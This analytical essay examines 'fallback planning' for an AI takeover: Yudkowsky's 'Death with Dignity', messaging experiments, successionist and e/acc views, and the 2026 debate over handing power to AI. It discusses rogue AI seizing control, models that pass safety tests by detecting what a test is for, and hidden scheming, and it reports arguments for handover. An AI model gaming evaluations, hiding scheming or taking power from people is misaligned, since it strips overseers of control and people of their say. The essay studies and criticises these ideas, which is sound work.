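Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds earns one unit, or bit, of dignity, so going from a 1% chance to a 2% chance earns about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Someone who counts in percentage points may see no reason to bother with the first improvement, but someone who counts in bits has as much reason to work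 for it as for the second.

He therefore presented the essay as advice to keep trying. When an imaginary questioner asked whether dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he called the idea ridiculous, because giving up would not raise the odds. He also warned against betting everything on one unlikely scheme, lying to keep people's spirits up, and doing unethical things out of desperation. He thought the people able to use an unexpected chance of survival would be those who had stayed honest about how bad things were.

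But Yudkowsky also admitted that he was trying "a little less hard" than before. He had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because effort makes the most difference at those odds. This is a sensible way to ration one's energy, and it supports the critics. If people work hardest when the outcome seems open, someone who convinces them that it is nearly settled will make them work less, even while telling them to carry on.

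Some readers thought the slogan did that. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but called his wording depressing, and pointed out that a web search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. Its proposed replacement, "play to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player looks for the few draws that could still win and plays as if one of them will come. In the comments, the writer reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail, but did not know how large the effect was.

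Other readers objected to the replacement. One commenter wanted anyone who adopted it to imagine somebody screaming at them that they do not know all their outs, because people who think they have only one chance left may act recklessly to take it.

Reactions to Yudkowsky's essay were just as mixed. One reader said it had brought them to tears, and another said its attitude amounted to giving up. A third said learning how little anyone knew about solving alignment had finally convinced them to work on it. We can't tell from these comments which reaction was more common, partly because readers who lost heart and left the field had little reason to come back and write about it.

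MIRI does not seem to have given up after the essay. In a 2024 strategy update, it expected to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its staff had become very pessimistic about alignment, and they responded by campaigning for governments to intervene. Pessimism about alignment can lead people to push for a halt instead, but a planner who has also lost hope in a halt has no similar alternative.

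### Experiments on fatalistic messages

The experiment that comes closest to testing the defeatism charge is in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, for which Hayes and Clerk (2021) surveyed 851 Americans on 27 March 2020. Some read an opinion piece whose author called the virus unstoppable and wanted to let it run its course. Others read one whose author argued that social distancing worked and would buy time for a vaccine. A third group read nothing.

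The fatalistic piece made people more fatalistic, by 0.17 standard deviations, but had no detectable overall effect on their support for measures such as staying at home. The optimistic piece raised support by 0.21 standard deviations. Hayes and Clerk can rule out a large fall in support after the fatalistic piece, but with about 280 people in each group, they could have missed a fall of up to roughly 0.17 standard deviations.

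Hayes and Clerk think the fatalistic piece led some people to give up and others to react against it by becoming more supportive, so the two effects cancelled out. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. The margin of error for the estimated fall in support due to fatalism just included zero. Their two questionnaires also overlapped, since one measured whether people thought staying home made a difference and the other whether they planned to stay isolated. Hayes and Clerk looked for traits that would predict who gave up and who pushed back, and found none.

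Experiments on climate change give the critics more support. In *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, people who read that climate change was intractable were more reluctant to take climate-friendly action than people who read something neutral. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a test of 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, in which positive messages did the most to encourage collective action.

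Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 approaches to encouraging climate action with 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message meant to arouse negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate. It also seemed to make people do less of a tedious task that paid for real trees, perhaps partly because the message took up time they could have spent on it. Gloomy messages may therefore get people talking without getting them to do anything difficult, which is a bad sign for a campaign that needs years of work. Still, a frightening message is different from a message that the danger is unstoppable.

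*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad) mobilised people least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to grasp. The finding is a problem for anyone who campaigns for a halt by talking about extinction, whether or not they also plan for successors.

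No participants in these experiments were told that respected experts were preparing for failure. The experiments mostly tested whether a message directly discourages its reader, whereas the defeatism charge is mainly about what people expect of each other. The German protest study did test those expectations, and found the opposite of what the charge predicts.

### A forecast, a wish and a campaign

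Fallback planners often reply that they can expect a takeover without wanting one, just as a doctor can expect a patient to die without wanting the death. This fully answers anyone who accuses them of bad faith. But it doesn't weaken the discouraging signal their planning sends, since colleagues who lose heart are reacting to the forecast. These colleagues may even find the forecast more convincing when it comes from someone who plainly hates the outcome.

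Planners also argue that hiding a forecast would make people trust them less. Yudkowsky argued in "Death with Dignity" that if good people lie about the odds, their statements stop being informative, and they can't work together when a real chance comes. MIRI likewise treats candour as a good default. Planners who argue this way accept that bad news may discourage people but think concealment would do more damage. That is likely if the concealment comes to light, because people would then distrust every hopeful statement too. But the argument supports honesty about the odds more than it supports fallback planning, since a researcher can say that a halt has a 10% chance and still spend all her time trying to bring one about.

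The best reply to the signalling claim is that a planner can also campaign for a halt. Granovetter's rioters respond to how many people are acting, whatever those people privately expect. A planner who signs the open letter therefore adds to that number, and colleagues who see her signature have less reason to think she has given up. The interviewer in *Transcript*, a question session that followed Yudkowsky's appearance on the podcast Bankless, quotes the line "We've given up hope, but not the fight," which he attributes to a MIRI director.

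Researchers who plan for valuable successors as a fallback can avoid signalling defeat by also campaigning for a halt, but only if people see the campaigning. A researcher who publishes on successors but supports a halt only in private looks the same to others as one who has given up. MIRI's staff show that deep pessimists can campaign hard, but they are not fallback planners, and nobody has counted how many of those do.

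## Respectability: whether the plans help people who want humanity replaced

A planner can campaign publicly for a halt and still help people who would refuse one. When serious researchers ask which AIs would make good successors, the question starts to look respectable, and so may the people who want a successor as soon as possible. How much harm this does depends on whether those people obstruct a halt and how much of their respectability comes from the planners' work.

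### What successionists want

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism a lasting image in the title of his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a passage in which he says future machines alarm him less than they alarm many others, because he considers them our progeny, "built in our image and likeness". He thinks they will carry on what matters about people, as children carry on a family.

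Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training an AI by reward), also compares AIs to children, but he is concerned with who has authority rather than with what survives of us, which was Moravec's point. He says parents guide and teach their children without treating them as machines to control, and that AI will be no different. This supports handover at least as well as replacement, since children can run their own lives while their parents are still alive. Christiano's example of an automated PepsiCo is a problem for both men, because calling a machine our child doesn't show that it resembles us.

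Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises events and hosts a podcast, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", according to a report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. He means an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. It would not need to resemble us. Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk he gave in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss that we can't imagine.

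Moravec would presumably be disappointed by a successor with nothing human about it, while Faggella would be disappointed by one that felt nothing, or felt less than it could have. An AI company researcher who sat beside Samuel after the talk was closer to Moravec. He was fine with humans not surviving because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human writing.

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, ask for even less. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement in 2022 and calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He argues from thermodynamics that futures in which matter captures and uses up more energy are more likely, and that people should help bring them about. Even if the physics is right, it gives no reason to help, because a future can be likely without being good. Verdon also sets no test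 that a successor could fail. Even an AI that felt nothing would satisfy his principle if it spread quickly, whereas Faggella would reject it.

### Musk's bootloader

Elon Musk is harder to classify. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in 2014 he tweeted that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he described the outcome he had warned about as a possible success, in which superintelligence spreads beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about safety.

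Later that month he explained himself more fully in a podcast interview, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said that no individual could stop the race to build AI, so he would rather take part than watch. He doubted that humans could keep final control over minds a million times more capable, and compared our future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He proposed making AI curious and truthful, so that it would find human civilisation too interesting to destroy. In a 1 December interview that 虎嗅网 also translated, he said that people might be only a bootloader but that he was still on the human team. He also recalled that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a speciesist for worrying about AI.

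Despite the headline, Musk's position is closer to fallback planning than to successionism. He expects humans to lose control of AI, wants them to survive it, and proposes curiosity as a trait that might help. Curiosity is a doubtful safeguard, since biologists dissect frogs out of curiosity. Musk also builds AI, so he is an example of how a developer can treat a successor's good character as a reason to keep building. A month earlier, though, he had asked the industry to slow down.

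### Wanting a successor and wanting it soon

Someone who wants humanity to have a successor can still want to wait for a good one. Faggella has said that his group, if anything, favours slowing AI progress to make sure it goes in the right direction. His podcast has a series on how to govern AI development. The guest in The Trajectory's *Connor Leahy* is an AI executive who wants to slam the brakes on the arms race, and the guest in The Trajectory's *Andrea Miotti* is the founder of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Faggella may not agree with his guests, but he has good reason to dislike a race, because hurried companies will probably build an unworthy successor.

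He would presumably disagree with Leahy and Miotti about how long a halt should last. He wrote in the invitation to an earlier party in San Francisco that the event was not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". A permanent halt would rule out the successor he hopes for, but a twenty-year pause might improve it. Verdon's followers have no such reason to wait, because they think the best thing people can do is develop advanced AI as fast as possible.

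Planners who make Faggella more respectable might therefore do little harm to a temporary halt, but making e/acc more respectable helps people who oppose any halt. Samuel shows that e/acc already has powerful supporters. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Some of these supporters may just like fast growth and few rules, since people can praise e/acc without welcoming the end of humanity.

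Samuel calls successionism highly influential, partly because staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Attendance is better evidence of interest than of agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there for keeping AI as a tool, and Faggella told him it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Samuel also found that some guests rejected the label "successionist" and wanted to enhance humans or merge them with machines.

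### Torres's objection to the label

Torres thinks those other guests matter more. In their view, the attention to AI successionism lets readers believe it is the only kind of pro-extinctionism in Silicon Valley. AI successionists want new machines to displace us. Torres worries more about people who want obedient machines so that they can upload their minds and live on as digital beings, which would also displace biological humans.

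Torres splits this agenda into two steps. People create or become a posthuman species, and then that species replaces humanity. Some people say they want only the first step, with humans and posthumans living side by side. Torres thinks coexistence is totally implausible, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

Torres's argument resembles MIRI's reason for thinking that an indifferent AI would get rid of us, and it has the same weakness. Posthumans who cared about us even slightly could leave us alone with little loss to themselves. Former humans seem more likely to care than a machine that was never human, although, judging from history, they might not. Anyone convinced by Torres's argument should also doubt the fallback planners' hope that an AI would leave humanity a small utopia.

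Torres's examples are weaker than the argument. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that people will need to merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that aims to preserve his brain for uploading. Amodei has written that medicine might one day increase human intelligence and that uploads might help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he added that uploading has risks. Neither man says that people who refuse such changes should disappear, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public. Another example is Yudkowsky, who once wondered aloud whether people are too sad in some ways to keep around. He is also among the best-known supporters of a halt, so Torres's category does not reliably identify who would oppose one.

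Torres is still right that counting self-declared AI successionists will miss people who could accept the end of biological humanity. Fallback planners can take only a small part of the blame for such views, because uploading and enhancement were popular in Silicon Valley long before anyone worked on making a rogue AI less spiteful.

### Kulveit's account of why successionism spreads

Kulveit's essay from October 2025 tries to explain why people adopt successionism, whether or not it is true. He treats ideas as evolving much like genes. People alter ideas as they pass them on, and the versions that are useful to their holders become common. He thinks successionism removes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.

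The clash is sharpest for people who build AI, most of whom know the argument that it could escape human control and also think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort, including grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and the wish to be on the winning side. People have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI might kill them. An engineer who comes to see AI as humanity's rightful heir can stop worrying about all of this, because she can believe that her work is heroic, that history is on her side and that the future will be good.

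Kulveit thinks people put successionism together from ideas that are already popular. They can borrow the view of some environmentalists that humans have behaved too badly to deserve the planet, and the anti-racist idea that preferring your own kind is bigotry. Page used the word "speciesist" in this second sense. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" borrows from the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who celebrated violence and later helped write the Fascist Manifesto. Kulveit also thinks chatbots now spread a mild version of successionism, with talk of partnership between humans and AI, because people keep using and sharing the chatbots that win their sympathy.

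As Kulveit admits, most people who feel the discomfort relieve it another way, by telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better if the good guys build AI first. He predicts that the pressure grows as powerful AI approaches and is greatest for people socially close to its builders. The lab staff at Faggella's symposium fit this prediction but hardly test it, since Faggella invited people who work in AI. A proper test would compare engineers at the labs with outsiders who know as much about AI, and Kulveit has no such data.

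His account also applies to fallback planning, which can relieve the same discomfort without requiring anyone to welcome extinction. The lab employee who told Teslo that he hoped for a benevolent AI could keep building it and still call extinction bad. That hope might lead some people towards successionism and comfort others enough that they don't need it. Nobody has followed such people for long enough to learn which is more common.

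### Ngo's worry about escalation

Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, criticised Kulveit's essay in its comments. He agreed that the way ideas spread is powerful and neglected, but thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He said someone could write nearly the same essay about AI safety. He saw Kulveit's essay as a new weapon in the conflict between people who fear AI and people who want more of it. He thought it was more sophisticated than calling worried people neurotic. He would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral one on how ideas spread, one arguing against successionism, and one on why people believe it.

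Other readers suggested ideas for Ngo's imagined essay. One wondered whether believing that doom is very likely was the comfortable position, since further bad news then hurts less and no one in particular is to blame for failure. Another repeated the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they know a terrible secret. Explanations of this sort can't settle which side is right if they can be used to discredit both.

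Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of doom and had notes for a post on it. In his experience, explaining why people believe an ideology nearly always weakens it, so any example would have annoyed somebody, though he accepted that he could have used several. He still thought successionism needed a special explanation, because questions about value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything, and because almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had discussed.

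Ngo's worry came true on a small scale in the comments on the essay. One reader had turned Kulveit's arguments into slogans, including one that equated replacement by AI with fascism. After seeing Ngo's comment, the reader felt bad about having made ammunition. Another replied that survival requires fighting, which requires ammunition. Fallback planners are likely to be drawn into any such fight because they use some of the successionists' words. If campaigners for a halt treat them as the enemy, the campaign will lose people who want it to succeed.

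### A modest claim and a strong one

Kulveit also accuses successionists of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when questioned while otherwise acting as if a stronger one were true. Here the modest claim is that some kind of succession might happen one day and might even be desirable, and the stronger claim is that the succession we will get if nobody prevents it is good.

Fallback planners need the modest claim but have good reason to reject the strong one. If the likely succession were already good, q in the break-even calculation would be close to 1, and planning could hardly raise it.

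But when planners work out what a good successor would be like, they make the modest claim easier to defend, and successionists can retreat to it more safely. One commenter thought Kulveit conceded too much by allowing that a wiser humanity might someday choose a handover. The commenter wrote that many successionists would say this was all they meant, and that since AI will probably take over one day, "we should prepare for that." A successionist who said this would sound just like a fallback planner, so planners can't expect outsiders to tell the two apart from their words alone.

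Estimates of how good the future would be by default are more useful to a successionist than research on AI traits. Christiano guesses that if people fail to align AI, it might still recover a quarter of the lost value, and Barnett puts the figure much higher for a utilitarian. Such figures support the strong successionist claim if they are quoted without their caveats. Research on traits could count against that claim, for example by finding that some training methods produce spiteful models.

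### How respectability could pass from planners to successionists

Christiano wrote about a "good successor" in 2018 and Faggella writes about a "worthy" one. Both define it by what a person would prefer, but their tests differ more than the similar wording suggests. On a scale where aligned AI is worth 1, Christiano's successor must be worth more than 0.9, while Faggella's must be better than humanity's own rule. If humanity's rule is also worth 1, an AI worth 0.95 passes Christiano's test and fails Faggella's, so the successionist has the stricter standard. Faggella is a successionist because he wants people to aim for an AI that passes his test, whereas Christiano hoped never to need a good successor.

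A listener who hears both men on a podcast may miss this, because the word "successor" suggests an orderly inheritance. Planners who use the word for an AI that has seized power make the seizure sound more legitimate than they think it is.

Successionism could also gain credibility by association with respected academics. Almost no philosophers support it, so a few respected names could make a noticeable difference, and Faggella seems to know this. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes him boasting that the party in San Francisco had drawn "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Trajectory's *Peter Singer* features one of the most influential living moral philosophers. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", features a former president of the Royal Society.

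A researcher who studies spite in language models has little prestige to lend compared with these names. Guests also come on the show for different reasons. The Trajectory's *Scott Aaronson* is about AI that develops human values without replacing them, and The Trajectory's *Richard Ngo* is about the range of good posthuman futures. Leahy and Miotti, who want to stop the race, have also been guests, so if appearing on the show is enough to make successionism respectable, they have helped do that too.

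The most worrying risk comes from publishing criteria for good successors. A company whose model met them could tell officials that the model would be benign even if it escaped control, and that a halt is therefore less urgent. The company wouldn't have to lie, because many bad models may meet the criteria too.

Suppose that 5% of the models a company might train would make good successors. The test passes 90% of these, and also 30% of the others, because some of them detect what the test is for. Out of 1,000 models, 45 good ones and 285 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has only a 14% chance of being good. If the test passed just 1% of the bad models, the chance would be about 83%. A company would report a pass in the same words in both cases, so outsiders could not tell which applied.

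Companies would also pick the criteria that are easiest to meet. Bentham's Bulldog asks for strong evidence that an AI is not secretly scheming, which no company can easily supply, and for an aptitude for philosophy, which a chatbot can quickly demonstrate. A company could publicize its AI's aptitude for philosophy without mentioning whether the AI might be scheming.

### Whether successionists cite the planners

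Critics have not cited a documented case of a successionist or accelerationist using fallback planners' work to argue for replacing humanity or for building AI faster. Kulveit's essay collects quotations from Moravec, Sutton, Faggella, Verdon and Andreessen but includes no fallback planner, though it would be a natural place to find them if they were an important source of successionist arguments. Samuel traces the movement's growth to Page and Verdon.

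The essay in Kulveit's collection that comes closest to an example is *The future of AI is already written*, by Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. They argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. Barnett has also argued that unaligned AI could be valuable, so the same person has argued for both speed and successors. But he didn't need a fallback plan for either argument, because he expects AIs to be fairly good without special effort.

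Christiano's essay has been public for eight years, so successionists have had plenty of time to cite it. But respectability can spread without citations. An official who has heard serious people discuss good successors may find Faggella less strange and hear him out without knowing why, and this effect would leave very little evidence.

Any help the plans give successionists would have to be fairly large to matter. Suppose successionists lower the chance of a halt by one percentage point, and would have a tenth less influence if fallback planning did not exist. Planning would then lower the chance of a halt by a tenth of a point through its effect on them. That is far below the limit of 2.4 points in the starting case of the break-even calculation, but almost half the limit of 0.23 points that applies if a successor is worth little. These numbers are invented, and a company that used planners'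 criteria to defeat a treaty could do much more damage by itself.

### What planners say in reply

Planners can point out that successionism is older than their work. Moravec published *Mind Children* thirty years before Christiano's essay, and Page was already accusing Musk of speciesism in 2015. So planners did not create the view, but they could still help it spread. Verdon founded e/acc four years after Christiano wrote, though his arguments come from physics and don't obviously draw on anyone's criteria for a valuable successor.

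Another reply is that most of the takeovers likely to happen would fail strict criteria. An AI that escapes from a company in a hurry will have no record of good decisions and no strong evidence that it isn't scheming, so it fails the tests that Bentham's Bulldog proposes. A critic can use the same tests to ask a successionist how he knows that a particular company's AI is a worthy successor. This wouldn't persuade Verdon, who doesn't think a successor has to be worthy. It should be more persuasive to Faggella and the lab researchers who attend his events, but only if someone other than the company does the testing.

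Criteria for a valuable successor also don't address who has the right to choose one. Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. An AI could be kind, wise and happy and still have no claim to a world whose owners had not agreed to give it up. Planners can accept this, because they are preparing for a takeover that nobody has authorised. It is a much bigger problem for successionists, because they want humanity to be replaced.

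Planners also warn that if careful people keep quiet, only enthusiasts will discuss successors. Kulveit, who considers successionism false and dangerous, agrees that people have to argue with it. He thinks flat denials that AIs could matter morally are unsound and will get harder to sustain once AIs plead for themselves. Samuel likewise thinks it isn't enough to insist that humans must stay as they are, since people have always changed themselves. She wants a humanism that helps people judge which changes are worth having. Neither thinks the answer is to design a better successor. Kulveit would rather make people wiser first, individually and together, and let them decide later whether to hand anything over.

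## Backlash: how open talk of AI rule can strengthen opposition

People who learn that experts are planning for AI rule may be horrified and demand that governments stop it. If enough of them do, fallback planning raises the chance of a halt, which is the opposite of what its critics expect.

Fear could produce this reaction. A voter who thought of an AI takeover as science fiction might hear that serious researchers are preparing for one and conclude that the danger is real. Fear is also one explanation for why people in the geoengineering experiments put more effort into prevention after learning about a fallback. Anger could have the same result if the voter feels that strangers are choosing her future rulers without asking her.

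In the break-even calculation, a backlash makes ε negative, because planning then raises the chance of a halt instead of lowering it. If planning alarmed people enough to raise that chance by one percentage point, it would add 0.01 × 0.925, or about 0.009, to the value of planning under the starting case's inputs. Better successors add 0.0225, so the backlash would increase the total benefit by about 40%. The backlash alone would make planning worthwhile, even if planning had no effect on AIs.

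But a planner who counted on this backlash would be hoping that the public hated her work. Anyone who wants to alarm people can also do it more easily by quoting AI developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

### How far the handover dispute applies

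The best case for studying this backlash is a dispute that ran from June to December 2026 over handover, the deliberate transfer of power to AIs that people trust. It bears on fallback planning only by analogy. The public has more reason to be angry with supporters of handover, who want AI to rule, than with fallback planners, who want to prevent that. But planners might cause more fear, because they are preparing for AIs that nobody trusts.

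Outsiders may not notice the difference between recommending a handover to AI and planning for one as a fallback. Teslo opened her November essay against handover with the resigned lab employee, although he wasn't recommending one and his view was close to that of a deeply pessimistic fallback planner.

### The June essay and its readers

Bentham's Bulldog argued in June that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their values when they find good reasons. He wanted to test AIs for scheming, philosophical aptitude and other traits, and he also wanted a period in which people made these decisions mostly in consultation with AI. He wrote that if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were coherent enough to be president, he would probably prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

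His guesses about value explain why he would accept such a large change. He thinks a fair compromise among reasonable moral views would produce less than 10% of the value of a future run on the correct moral theory, if there is one. He thinks an unsteered future would be worth less than 10% of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the best. He expects human control to leave the future unsteered, because few people try to find out what would be best or act on the answer. If he is right, keeping humans in charge could lose over 99% of the future's potential value. Someone who doubts those guesses has much less reason to give up human control.

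He offers several replies to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people. Voters already hand power to representatives. Digital minds could vastly outnumber humans, so denying them political rights might disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Humans could also keep the resources near Earth while AIs decided what to do with distant space. The comparison with representatives depends on whether humans could vote the AIs out. On a Forethought podcast, he discussed whether a handover should be reversible or we should "tie ourselves to the mast".

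Some of Forethought's readers praised the essay, and one wrote only "Oh hell no". The strongest objection was that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind, so they could create huge numbers of digital voters to serve their own interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that he favoured handing over control only to smart, reflective and virtuous AIs, and that an AI controlled by a corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could make its AIs virtuous to encourage a handover and seize control afterwards, since it would still be able to rewrite them. This is a good reply, because an AI's character at the time of the handover doesn't protect it from later changes.

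Another reader asked an AI to criticise the essay and posted the result. The AI called verification a fatal problem because philosophers disagree about the answers, so nobody can mark an AI's work in moral philosophy. These objections are weak evidence of how the wider public would react, since they are mostly about how a handover would work and came from people who had chosen to read a long essay on the subject.

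### Alexander's essay and Teslo's reply

In October the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo calls the most prominent intellectual in Silicon Valley, published "Against Against Handover", which described several forms a handover to AI might take. As Teslo understands him, he prefers the fifth, which he called "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. He suggested simply prompting it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

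Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, but she would object even if someone proved it. She asks what democracy would mean if people were kept in comfort but no longer decided their civilisation's direction, and when most of humanity would have consented to this. She also worries about how people would stay useful to one another once AI had replaced their labour.

Better evidence about AI character would strengthen the case for Alexander's proposal, because he cares whether the AI is aligned, but it would not answer Teslo's question about consent. Bentham's Bulldog addresses that question more directly, arguing that on several plausible views, a system of government is desirable because it makes good decisions, whether or not the public has a say in them. Teslo thinks having a say is part of what makes a future good.

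The analogy with fallback planning is also weakest on consent, because planners aren't asking anyone to accept a rogue AI's rule.

Some people were put off when writers they admired talked about handover. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) calls Alexander one of his role models as a writer, but says Alexander's essay recently gave him the same uneasy feeling as Musk's remark about humanity as a bootloader and a talk whose slides were full of text that Claude had obviously written.

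### Williams on effective altruism

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argued on 19 November that effective altruists had become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and that humanists should lead the opposition to superintelligence instead.

If many of the people who warn about AI would accept its rule under the right conditions, they may settle for better conditions when they could have pressed for a stop. This worry is separate from the concern that voters will lose interest in a halt. In a later post, Williams called handover mainstream within effective altruism and cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo was giving a personal estimate and had recently moved to San Francisco. Even if she is right, most of the community does not support handover, and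 supporters who take the tests seriously have a reason to want more time to carry them out. Williams's argument is strongest when applied to people who favour handover and work at companies that profit from hurrying.

### The Axios story and Amodei's denial

By late November AI executives were arguing in public about handing authority to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

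Mills collected remarks by Amodei that seemed to support the employees' view. In a February interview he said that people would want AI to make decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AIs would lead research projects and give orders to humans. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. She also cited an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

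These remarks support the charge to different degrees. A country gives up very little control over its future by letting AI drive its cars, but a lot by letting AI decide who receives what. Mills reports that proponents of handover use self-driving cars as an example, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are demonstrably safer. The argument works for driving because people agree on what a crash is and can count crashes. They don't agree on what a fair economy is, so an AI can't build up a similar record there.

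Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he added that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

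His rivals had already taken similar positions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman described a gradual handover as a "terrible idea" at a New York Times event that month. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called support for handover the "silent consensus" and told Mills it was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, although not everyone there thought it was good. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, denied being part of any such consensus.

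### Whether the denial is believable

Williams did not believe Amodei. He argued on 5 December that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Mowshowitz disagreed, finding the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest exception he found was the 2023 slide, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. He also thought that what the Axios story attributed to "top AI executives" was largely a line that OpenAI often puts out.

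Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance". This criticism applies even if Amodei is sincere, since someone can honestly oppose government by AI and still sell systems that take over one decision after another.

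That could lead to the same outcome. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science because the systems that run them will be too complicated. If people can't understand those systems, they may be unable to correct them, even if no government ever agreed to a handover. Amodei's distinction between ruling people and doing tasks is clear for one task, but it gets harder to maintain as AI takes on more of them.

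Mowshowitz thinks the executives have no workable alternative. He calls their position "The Plan is No Plan." In his view, they know handover is deeply unwanted, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AIs will work out the rest. He gives the example of Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak says humans would quickly lose control on the current path. His plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

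If Mowshowitz is right that every alternative to handover is at least as bad or would fail, then anyone who rejects handover should also reject building superintelligence. The dispute could then help campaigners for a halt, who can ask executives who have publicly ruled out handover what they intend to do instead. But the executives can simply keep promising human control without explaining how it would work, and that promise may satisfy a voter who was alarmed by handover.

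### What the public thinks of AI rule

The most direct evidence comes from a Blue Rose Research poll that asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures that people in Silicon Valley regard as utopias. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that Americans do not find these futures desirable, and Williams cites her essay as evidence that handover is extremely unpopular. Because the poll asked about AI going well by its builders' standards, promising that AI rulers would be benevolent may do little to reassure the public. That would be a problem for supporters of handover, but it would also weaken the fear that a valuable successor would comfort ordinary voters.

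Teslo contrasts the poll with an interview that spread widely online. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and that people should be angry with him and other AI developers. He wasn't worried about meeting angry people, because "we live in a bubble".

Other surveys measure opposition to AI without asking who should rule:

- Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the one by Pew, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.
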